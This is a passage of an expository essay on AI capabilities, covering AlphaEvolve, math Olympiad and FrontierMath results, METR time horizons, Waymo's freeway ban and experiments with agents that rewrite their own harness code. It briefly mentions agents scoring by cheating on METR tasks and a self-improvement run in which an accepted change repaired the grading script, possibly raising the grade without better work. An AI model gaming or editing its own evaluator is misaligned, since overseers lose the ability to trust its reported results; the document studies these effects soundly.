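The three programs above each worked in one science, but AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can work on any problem whose solutions can be scored automatically. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its procedure.

1. The user supplies a program that works, however badly, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function *h* that scores the result.
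2. A harness selects some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. In 2025, this was a combination of two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and calculates *h*.
5. The program and its score go into the database, and the process repeats.

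FunSearch, an earlier Google system of the same type, needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve needs thousands, so it can use about 100 hours of computing time to evaluate a single candidate.

The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or square tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49 and also works on blocks within larger tables. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement of this kind in 56 years, and a catalogue at the University of Lille now lists a version that doesn't need complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks, the new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's for a table with 4,096 rows and columns. Extra additions could easily cancel that reduction, so the result is mainly of mathematical interest.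 In total, AlphaEvolve improved the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix.

Google also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In another, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

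Google's own computers provide stronger evidence of usefulness. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should take each new job. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve arrived at the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The two fractions are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule avoids machines on which the job would use up the memory and leave the processor idle. A job that needs half of each on one machine scores −3 there. On a machine where it would need 10% of the processor and 60% of the memory, it scores about −6.9. Engineers developed the rule in a simulator based on past workloads, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then installed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of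 Google's computing capacity, and Google had relied on it for over a year by the time of the May 2025 announcement.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini. The new version was 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The work took days instead of several months. Gemini proposed the changes, so it in effect helped to speed up its own training. A routine that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if that saved 1% of the total, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even an instant kernel would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%. Separately, AlphaEvolve made attention, another central routine of language models, 32% faster on graphics chips, and the code around it 15% faster.

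AlphaEvolve's 2025 hardware result was a modest improvement to an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, one of Google's AI chips. Engineers asked for a smaller version that used less power, and AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and put the change into a forthcoming TPU. However, the software that turns circuit descriptions into layouts had independently found the same saving.

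A year later, Google DeepMind claimed more in *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes an AlphaEvolve circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design TPUs, though it already had a specialised system, AlphaChip, for arranging the parts of a chip. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, in two days instead of months, and cut by 20% the excess data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage.

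The same announcement lists results outside computing infrastructure:

- 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants with a model that corrects DNA sequences
- circuits with a tenth of the previous error for simulating molecules on a quantum computer
- delivery routes that are 10.4% more efficient for a logistics company
- a power-grid model that finds workable solutions 88% of the time instead of 14%

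These results are harder to judge than the 2025 ones because the announcement gives few details about how they were measured. The grid result comes only from simulations so far, as Google's Pushmeet Kohli acknowledges. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*.

### The work behind the score

In all four cases, a program could test many candidates with little effort because somebody had already built a good evaluator. Comparing three person-months with five leaves out the decades of physics behind the antenna simulator. Other cases also relied on earlier work that such comparisons leave out, including the protein structures that biologists measured one at a time and the theory behind DFT.

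The quality of the evaluator also largely explains how useful the results were. GNoME ran by far the largest search but had the least real-world success, because its evaluator ignored temperature and did not test whether a crystal had any practical use. AlphaEvolve's test of the Gemini routine measured running time on real TPUs, which was exactly what Google wanted to reduce.

An evaluator for AlphaEvolve can be a few lines of code, but those lines may be hard to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and scientists who used the system, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested many of the problems in the 2025 work and advised on how to state them. ST5's engineers did similar work when they gave up the four-armed antenna. So people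 chose the problem and defined what would count as a solution, and they often revised that definition after seeing what the program produced.

### Out of the simulator

The antenna moved easily from the simulator to real use, although it is the closest real counterpart to the wing in the argument that success in a simulator is little evidence of success in the world. The simulator was accurate enough that a design found in it worked in the test chamber and then in orbit. But the move depended on engineers, who noticed that branching wires were hard to make and removed them from the search.

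Proteins cost more to take from a computer design to a tested molecule. Each design that passes the computer check has to be made from a synthetic gene and tested in a laboratory, and some fail. Good predictors have made this affordable by reducing the number of proteins researchers need to make. Most of GNoME's crystals have not been made, because making a new compound is slow and for many of them nobody has a reason to start.

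For AlphaEvolve, there is often almost no gap between testing and use, because code is already in the environment where it will run. Where a gap remained, Google took precautions. The data-centre rule could only rank machines that the existing scheduler had already found suitable, so a bad rule could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Human experts checked that the faster attention code was correct for every possible input.

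The wing argument is therefore too pessimistic about narrow systems, whose designs often work in reality. Its claim about general agents is better supported, because in every case people connected the program's variables to the world and users had already expressed the goal as a score, so none of these systems had to do either.

### A general model in a narrow job

AlphaEvolve partly fits both sides of the debate, though much of its design is consistent with Karnofsky's and Drexler's views. People set the goal, a fixed evaluator scores every proposal, and the system returns a program that engineers can read before they use it. Users give it one narrow score to optimise at a time, so it does not need a score for general intelligence.

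However, its proposals come from a general language model. Earlier evolutionary programs turned one candidate into another using rules that people wrote for each kind of problem, such as ST5's instructions for bending wire. Gemini instead uses what it learned in pretraining, so the same system can work on circuits, schedules and spheres in 11 dimensions. Drexler expected separate services for such different jobs.

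Novikov and colleagues tested how much each part of AlphaEvolve contributes. Results on matrix multiplication were clearly worse with only a small model, and also with the full set of models but no evolutionary loop, so that every proposal started from the same initial program. The loop is not hard to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can run on freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

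A better language model can improve the proposals without improving the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues accept this limit and exclude any task that requires people to run experiments by hand.

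## Whether general systems have overtaken specialised ones

General models propose changes inside narrow programs such as AlphaEvolve, and in some fields they now beat specialised systems outright. Mathematics is the clearest case, because both kinds of system have been tested on the same examination.

### The Olympiad, one year apart

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how Google DeepMind tried the 2024 problems with two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 worked only on geometry, while AlphaProof worked on the other problems by searching for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

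AlphaProof learned much as AlphaZero had learned chess. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, and trained on each proof that Lean accepted. It kept training during the contest, on its own variations of the contest problems. Lean served as the evaluator, and it is never wrong about whether a proof is valid, just as the rules of chess are never wrong about the result of a game.

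People had to translate the six problems into formal language before the systems could start. The systems solved all but the two combinatorics problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days.

Google used a general model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit. It solved five problems for 35 points, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked the answers. Willison (2025) noted that an OpenAI model got the same score on the same five problems.

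The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and elapsed time leaves out how many chips were running at once. Google had also given this version of Gemini extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems, while AlphaProof had started from a pretrained language model. Gemini beat AlphaProof, but neither system was purely general or purely specialised. Still, Gemini also did the translation work that had required human experts in 2024, which is hard to explain by a favourable set of problems.

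### Research mathematics

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model that also writes software and fills in tax forms, reached 97.6% on a revised version. The Chinese outlet 量子位 reported that the model had also solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

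Open problems are a harder test than FrontierMath Tier 4, where every answer is already known to somebody, and general models have solved some of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list several such results from 2026, including a disproof of the unit distance conjecture by an OpenAI system in May and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which a mathematician found with Claude Fable 5 in July. They point out that such announcements leave out the failures, the cost and the amount of human help. To measure a success rate, they chose 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026 and gave five models $300 per problem, with no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none.

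The 3% score is far below 97.6%, but it represents two solved open problems that had been picked for their interest and difficulty. They cost at most $20,400 in total, and the models might well have solved more with a larger budget. The models had to write their solutions in Lean, so the checker is the specialised part of AlphaProof that has lasted best. A general model supplies the ideas, and a narrow program tests whether they work, rejecting invalid proofs however persuasive they seem.

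The general models are not equally good at everything. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability and 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Drexler was right to a small degree that different tasks would favour different designs, but both of these systems can do both jobs.

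### Planning with blocks and without instructions

For several years planning looked like the exception. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench, a set of tests that included the blocks problem described earlier. A model read each problem in English and wrote a plan, and a program checked whether the plan worked. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, though a child could do most of them. When the researchers replaced the action names with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast", it solved hardly any, although the logic was the same. GPT-4 seemed to be drawing on text about blocks more than on any general method of planning.

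In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved fewer than a quarter of the problems that needed 20 to 40 steps. A conventional planning program solved all the standard problems, disguised or not, in a fraction of a second each. In a comparison the following year, on harder domains from the planning community's competition, GPT-5 performed roughly as well as LAMA, a well-regarded conventional planner, though GPT-5 still did worse when the names were disguised.

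These results are now mostly of historical interest. Newer tests also withhold the rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. No STRIPS planner can attempt them, because it needs the operators in advance. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test and 99.9% with an adapter for the model's provider (EconoTimes, 2026), so a large part of the result depended on the code around the model. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of jobs on an ordinary desktop computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the previous model.

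A conventional planner is still the better choice for a large problem already stated in formal terms. It is faster and costs almost nothing to run, and some planners can guarantee the shortest plan. General models have taken over the earlier step of working out what the problem is. A model can then write the formal description and pass it to the planner.

### What specialists still do better

Chess engines remain ahead of general models because they need far less computation to examine each position. Stockfish, a free engine, examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. A language model with 100 billion active parameters does about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one fragment of a word, and it needs many fragments to work through a single line of play. General models have become much better at chess, but no plausible improvement would make generating text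 a sensible way to search a game tree.

Biologists in 2026 still rely on AlphaFold2 and related systems to predict protein structures. A prediction is a list of positions for thousands of atoms. The knowledge needed to produce it comes from measured structures, and very little of that knowledge has been written down in prose.

Weather forecasting is similar. GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the atmosphere's state six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, and 40 rounds give a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Each state has some 235 million numbers (227 values at each of about a million points on the globe), far more than a language model can read at once. GraphCast was more accurate than the best conventional forecast on about 90% of the quantities tested, and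 the European weather centre has run a broadly similar network as part of its daily service since February 2025.

All three fields have a huge supply of data, in the form of numbers or positions instead of text, and a clear score. These are the conditions given in the narrow-first argument. The specialised systems' lead matters less than it might, because a general agent can run them. An agent that has to win a chess match can download Stockfish, and one that needs a protein's shape can call AlphaFold2. This is close to the world Drexler predicted, in which each task goes to whichever service suits it best, although he did not expect the program that assigns the tasks to be so capable itself.

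### The price of breadth

GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. At their top speed of 275 trillion operations a second, which no real program sustains, they would have done

32 × (2.75 × 10¹⁴) × (2.4 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading general model of July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than 20,000 times as much computing as one of the world's best specialised models took, and developers have continued to scale up since.

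This is the best evidence that general systems are harder to build, if "harder" means more expensive to train. Someone who needs only weather forecasts has no good reason to train Grok 4. But the comparison omits researchers' labour. If a specialised model takes ten researchers a year, 20,000 such models would take 200,000 person-years, and each would also need a clean data set and a good performance metric. GraphCast learned from four decades of reconstructed weather data, and few other tasks have comparable data. The large expense of training a general model comes once, after which a new task may need only a prompt or some extra training, as Gemini received for the Olympiad.

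In 2011 nobody could have bought enough computing power for a model like Grok 4 at any price, which is one reason it seemed natural to expect specialised systems to spread field by field.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Olympiad and blocks problems are short. For an agent that works alone, the length of the jobs it can finish matters more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it.

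1. METR hires professionals to do the tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which it got the score by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve for the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

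 *p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)))

4. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half, so *t*₅₀ = 2^(*a*/*b*).

The constant *b* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for other success rates gives *t*₈₀ = *t*₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/*b*) and *t*₉₉ = *t*₅₀ × 2^(−4.6/*b*). If *b* is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is about eight hours and the 99% horizon about 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks to measure them, so the 12-minute figure is only what the curve implies. Still, it shows how much the answer depends on the reliability required.

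The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that the leading model in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of much more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The interval was wide because METR was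 running out of long tasks. It had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January (METR, 2026), but only 31 of these took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

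Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it equally harder for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to get from 30 minutes to five hours, so part of the early growth in horizons overstates how much the models improved. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which means the speed of the trend is better established than any single point on it.

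A program can score the results of nearly all these tasks, as it can in chess. METR's November update added a few tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal writes that METR nevertheless rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

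Everyday work may be harder for agents than METR's tasks because it is messy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of agents. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on real work tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. From METR's trend, Naam would have expected roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those expected lengths indirectly, by converting a model's score on a general index into a task length, and some of the employees' requests may have been impossible for anyone, but neither point seems likely to explain a factor of 30. People evidently give agents many small jobs that depend on knowledge of a particular company and its code, and a newly hired engineer would struggle with some of those too.

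### A narrow task on an open road

Driving is about as narrow as a useful job gets. A car's computer must choose how sharply to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake, many times a second. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, two years before Karnofsky and Tallinn's debate. Waymo's cars have carried passengers without a human driver for years, but in November 2026 they were not allowed on California's freeways.

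On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, there had been repeated incidents of this kind, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second halt of the year. It had been offering them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

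Waymo's own safety analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers, and the company says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. The problems arose in rare situations where a row of cones or a police officer's car changed what drivers were supposed to do, which a person would have understood at once.

Olympiad problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and they require real invention. They are still more forgiving than driving, because everything relevant is in the problem statement, nothing changes while the solver thinks, and a wrong attempt wastes only time. A model can try a thousand approaches and submit the best, whereas a car gets one attempt at each construction site. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a mistake that happens on one ride in 100,000 happens about five times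 a week. An agent with a 50% success rate would be far too unreliable for this work.

The width of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty, because how open the surroundings are and how rare failures must be can matter more. This is evidence against the idea that narrow systems come first because they are narrow. But it fits the commenter's argument about wings well, since a simulator full of ordinary traffic may leave out the closures that caused the trouble. The ban is one regulator's decision, and a stricter or more lenient regulator might have judged the same cars differently.

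### Scoring the old forecasts

With the record this far along, most of what the two sides expected in 2011 and 2012 can be checked.

| Expectation | Who held it | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary narrow systems arrive before general AI | Karnofsky | Right about the order for chess, Go and proteins; wrong for most office work, software and much of mathematics, where general models got there first |
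| People will mostly build systems that report and leave the acting to them | Karnofsky | Right for the first widely used chatbots; companies now sell agents as well |
| A short loop of code turns a general planner into an agent | Tallinn, with Karnofsky agreeing | Right about the code, which is a harness; reliable agents also needed a good deal more training |
| A planner that beats people at hard problems in any domain must be able to do original research and write programs | Yudkowsky | Consistent with the record, since the models that solve open problems are also strong programmers |

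The largest surprise, which the table leaves out, is that AI systems became broad several years before they could act independently. GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 could discuss law, chemistry and cookery, but could not reliably carry out a task such as booking a train ticket. Karnofsky was partly right to describe a general planner that only reports, but the systems that arrived predicted text and did very little planning. Yudkowsky thought that general ability and the ability to pursue goals would share much of their machinery, but for a few years AI systems had the first and little of the second. Ngo came nearest when he suggested that AI might understand the world well before it was inclined to act on it, but he wrote that in 2021, when GPT-3 was already out.

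In about 2023, participants in an online discussion among people concerned with AI risk debated whether the tool camp or the agent camp had been right. One thought both had been fairly wrong. AI had become much more general than the tool camp would have predicted, but it was hardly an agent, which surprised this participant, who had expected that much generality to require agency. The participant called the dispute roughly a draw, perhaps with a slight edge to Karnofsky, who had claimed only that AI need not be an agent. Another disagreed, arguing that the field was plainly heading for general agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. This second participant said the prediction would have been badly wrong if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still little more than autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without people and could not learn on the job, even though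 nobody had deliberately slowed things down.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Learning on the job is the one ability still largely missing. After three years, the verdict of a draw therefore looks out of date. Karnofsky's narrower point still holds, since ChatGPT showed that a system can be very general without being much of an agent. His expectation that people would be content with such systems has held up poorly, and less well than Tallinn and Branwen's view that competition would push owners towards agents.

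ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Opus 4.5, with its five-hour horizon, in November 2025. Developers therefore took three years to get from a broad system that answers questions to one that can do half a day's software work alone. They did it with the same kind of network, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses. Making a broad system work independently added fairly little difficulty in software, where tests can score the work, but independent driving on freeways is still causing trouble after 17 years.

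## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Programming was the first work agents learned to do for hours without help. An agent's harness is itself a program, so an agent that can repair other people's software can also try to improve its own. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2023, nearly all with the underlying model's weights fixed.

The results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

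1. The agent gets better at the tasks that researchers use to judge its changes.
2. The gain carries over to tasks that had no influence on which changes survived.
3. The improved agent is also better at improving agents.

Self-improvement is recursive in the strict sense only if the agent becomes a better improver.

### The common loop

Most of the experiments follow the same steps.

1. Researchers supply a simple agent, a set of tasks and an evaluator that scores the results.
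2. A control program picks one of the existing versions of the agent as the parent.
3. An agent, often the parent itself, reads the logs of the parent's failures, proposes a change and writes it into a copy of the parent's code.
4. A quick check removes copies that no longer run.
5. The changed agent attempts the tasks, and the evaluator scores it.
6. The control program keeps or discards the new version and goes back to step 2.

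In the formula from Liu and colleagues, the harness is *X*, the scores are *Φ*, and the improver *I* is everything that proposes and selects changes. In most of these systems, the agent can rewrite only part of *I*, because it cannot change the control program or the evaluator, which people wrote.

The self-rewriting loop needs a capable model. STOP, one of the earliest examples, had a language model rewrite a program that improved other programs. *Dalek* (2026) notes that STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Before models about as strong as GPT-4 existed, more rounds would probably have made such a system worse.

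### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems is named after the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The agent's tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real Python projects.

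Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%, about the same share as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. A second experiment used OpenAI's o3-mini model to attempt Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and the share solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

A human engineer might have made the same changes. The agent gave itself the ability to view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text. It also began to make several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account when writing new ones, and to have a model pick the best.

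The control program kept every version that could still edit code, including poor ones, and favoured parents with high scores and few children. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues made the program always build on the latest version instead, the results were worse because a single bad edit held back every later version.

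One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts the cost of such a search at upwards of $22,000. Later systems have made larger gains with fewer resources. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports a rise from 50.8% to 93.2% on Polyglot after 24 rewriting steps with a small Qwen model. So there is little doubt that agents can raise their scores on the tasks used to judge their changes.

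### A better agent or just more attempts

An agent that learns to try every task five times will usually score higher than one that tries once, but running the original agent five times could have given much the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with versions that lacked one of its parts, but not with the original agent making repeated attempts.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison for a different harness-rewriting method. Each method had the same budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the tasks' own tests were available to pick out a successful attempt, five independent attempts with the original harness raised the average score of three models from 67.6% to 82.0%. Rewriting the harness raised it only to 69.7%.

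They also had agents rewrite their harness using 45 of the tasks, chose the best version with ten more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points, but a jump as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's would have shown up.

Rewriting the harness helped much more in unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules by experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness as it played, with 2,000 actions in both cases. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that compares successive images of the game. Wang and colleagues suggest that a new harness adds little on most terminal tasks because a basic command line is already enough. Editing a harness seems to help most when the agent needs a tool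 it lacks. However, the agents adapted to one game at a time, and the experiment did not test whether their changes would help in the next game.

### Telling a small gain from luck

If a rewrite raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 52% and each version attempts 5,000 tasks, as in the earlier example of an agent editing its harness, the gain equals two standard errors. That is too small to detect reliably. Measured differences scatter around the true one, so a test with a two-standard-error threshold would miss the gain about half the time.

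To detect the gain four times in five, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With *n* tasks per version, one standard error is about √(0.5/*n*), so this requires

*n* = 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.02)² = 9,800 tasks per version.

Giving both versions the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose they get different results on only 10% of tasks, with the new version alone succeeding on 6% and the old one alone on 4%. Then 0.1 replaces 0.5 in the formula, and 1,960 tasks are enough.

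Polyglot has 225 tasks. Zhang and colleagues judged most versions on 60 tasks or fewer and reserved a 200-task test for the strongest SWE-bench agents. With 60 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions' scores is about nine points, or about four if both versions are tested on the same tasks and their results differ as little as in the example. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement, but not to distinguish a two-point gain from a two-point loss.

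A larger test would be expensive. Fu and colleagues report that 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost $6 and take 2.6 hours of processor time. At that rate, 1,960 tasks would cost about $235 for each version of the agent and nearly $19,000 for 80 versions. The expense matters more as an agent improves, because the large gains are likely to come first, and smaller gains take larger tests to detect.

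Testing many versions creates another problem, because the highest score probably reflects luck as well as ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set of 225, which implies about 29% on the other 175. That is still twice the first agent's score, so most of the gain was real.

### Gains on other tasks

Zhang and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements transferred to another benchmark and to a newer model. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The gain was smaller for the agent developed on Polyglot, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. When they replaced the underlying model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. A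 good harness can therefore remain useful with a newer model, but all of these tests were in programming.

The most thorough test of wider gains comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed sum of money to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and can see a public score as it works. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises a private grade, based on data the research agent never sees. The fixed budget keeps a version from winning simply by spending more.

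In an 8-day run in 2026, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

Seven accepted changes are weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose that none of the rewrites made any difference and the grades varied purely by chance. The *k*th grade would then be the highest so far with probability 1/*k*, so the loop would accept on average

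1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 rewrites.

Two more complete runs accepted two and four changes. One change in the final version also repaired a scoring script that had crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The repair may have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher.

The stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

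| Benchmark | Work | First agent | Final agent | Weco's human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimisation problems from programming contests | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | Improving code from machine-learning research | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
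| WeatherBench 2 | Improving a physics-based weather model | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the first one on all four, by margins that are unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the human-engineered agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. The two are about level on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, and the weather forecasting result comes from three runs on a single task. The large gain on weather forecasting is still interesting because the tasks that guided the rewrites included nothing like it.

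Shorter prompts explain some of the improvement. The first agent put its whole history into most prompts, so they kept growing. The final agent used short summaries, which made a typical prompt between seven and 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark, so the same money could pay for more steps. The final agent also spread its effort over five strategies, whereas the first always built on the highest-scoring solution. Srikanth and colleagues say they do not know which of the changes matter. One rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions that had merely been lucky, changed no choices when they replayed it on the held-out runs.

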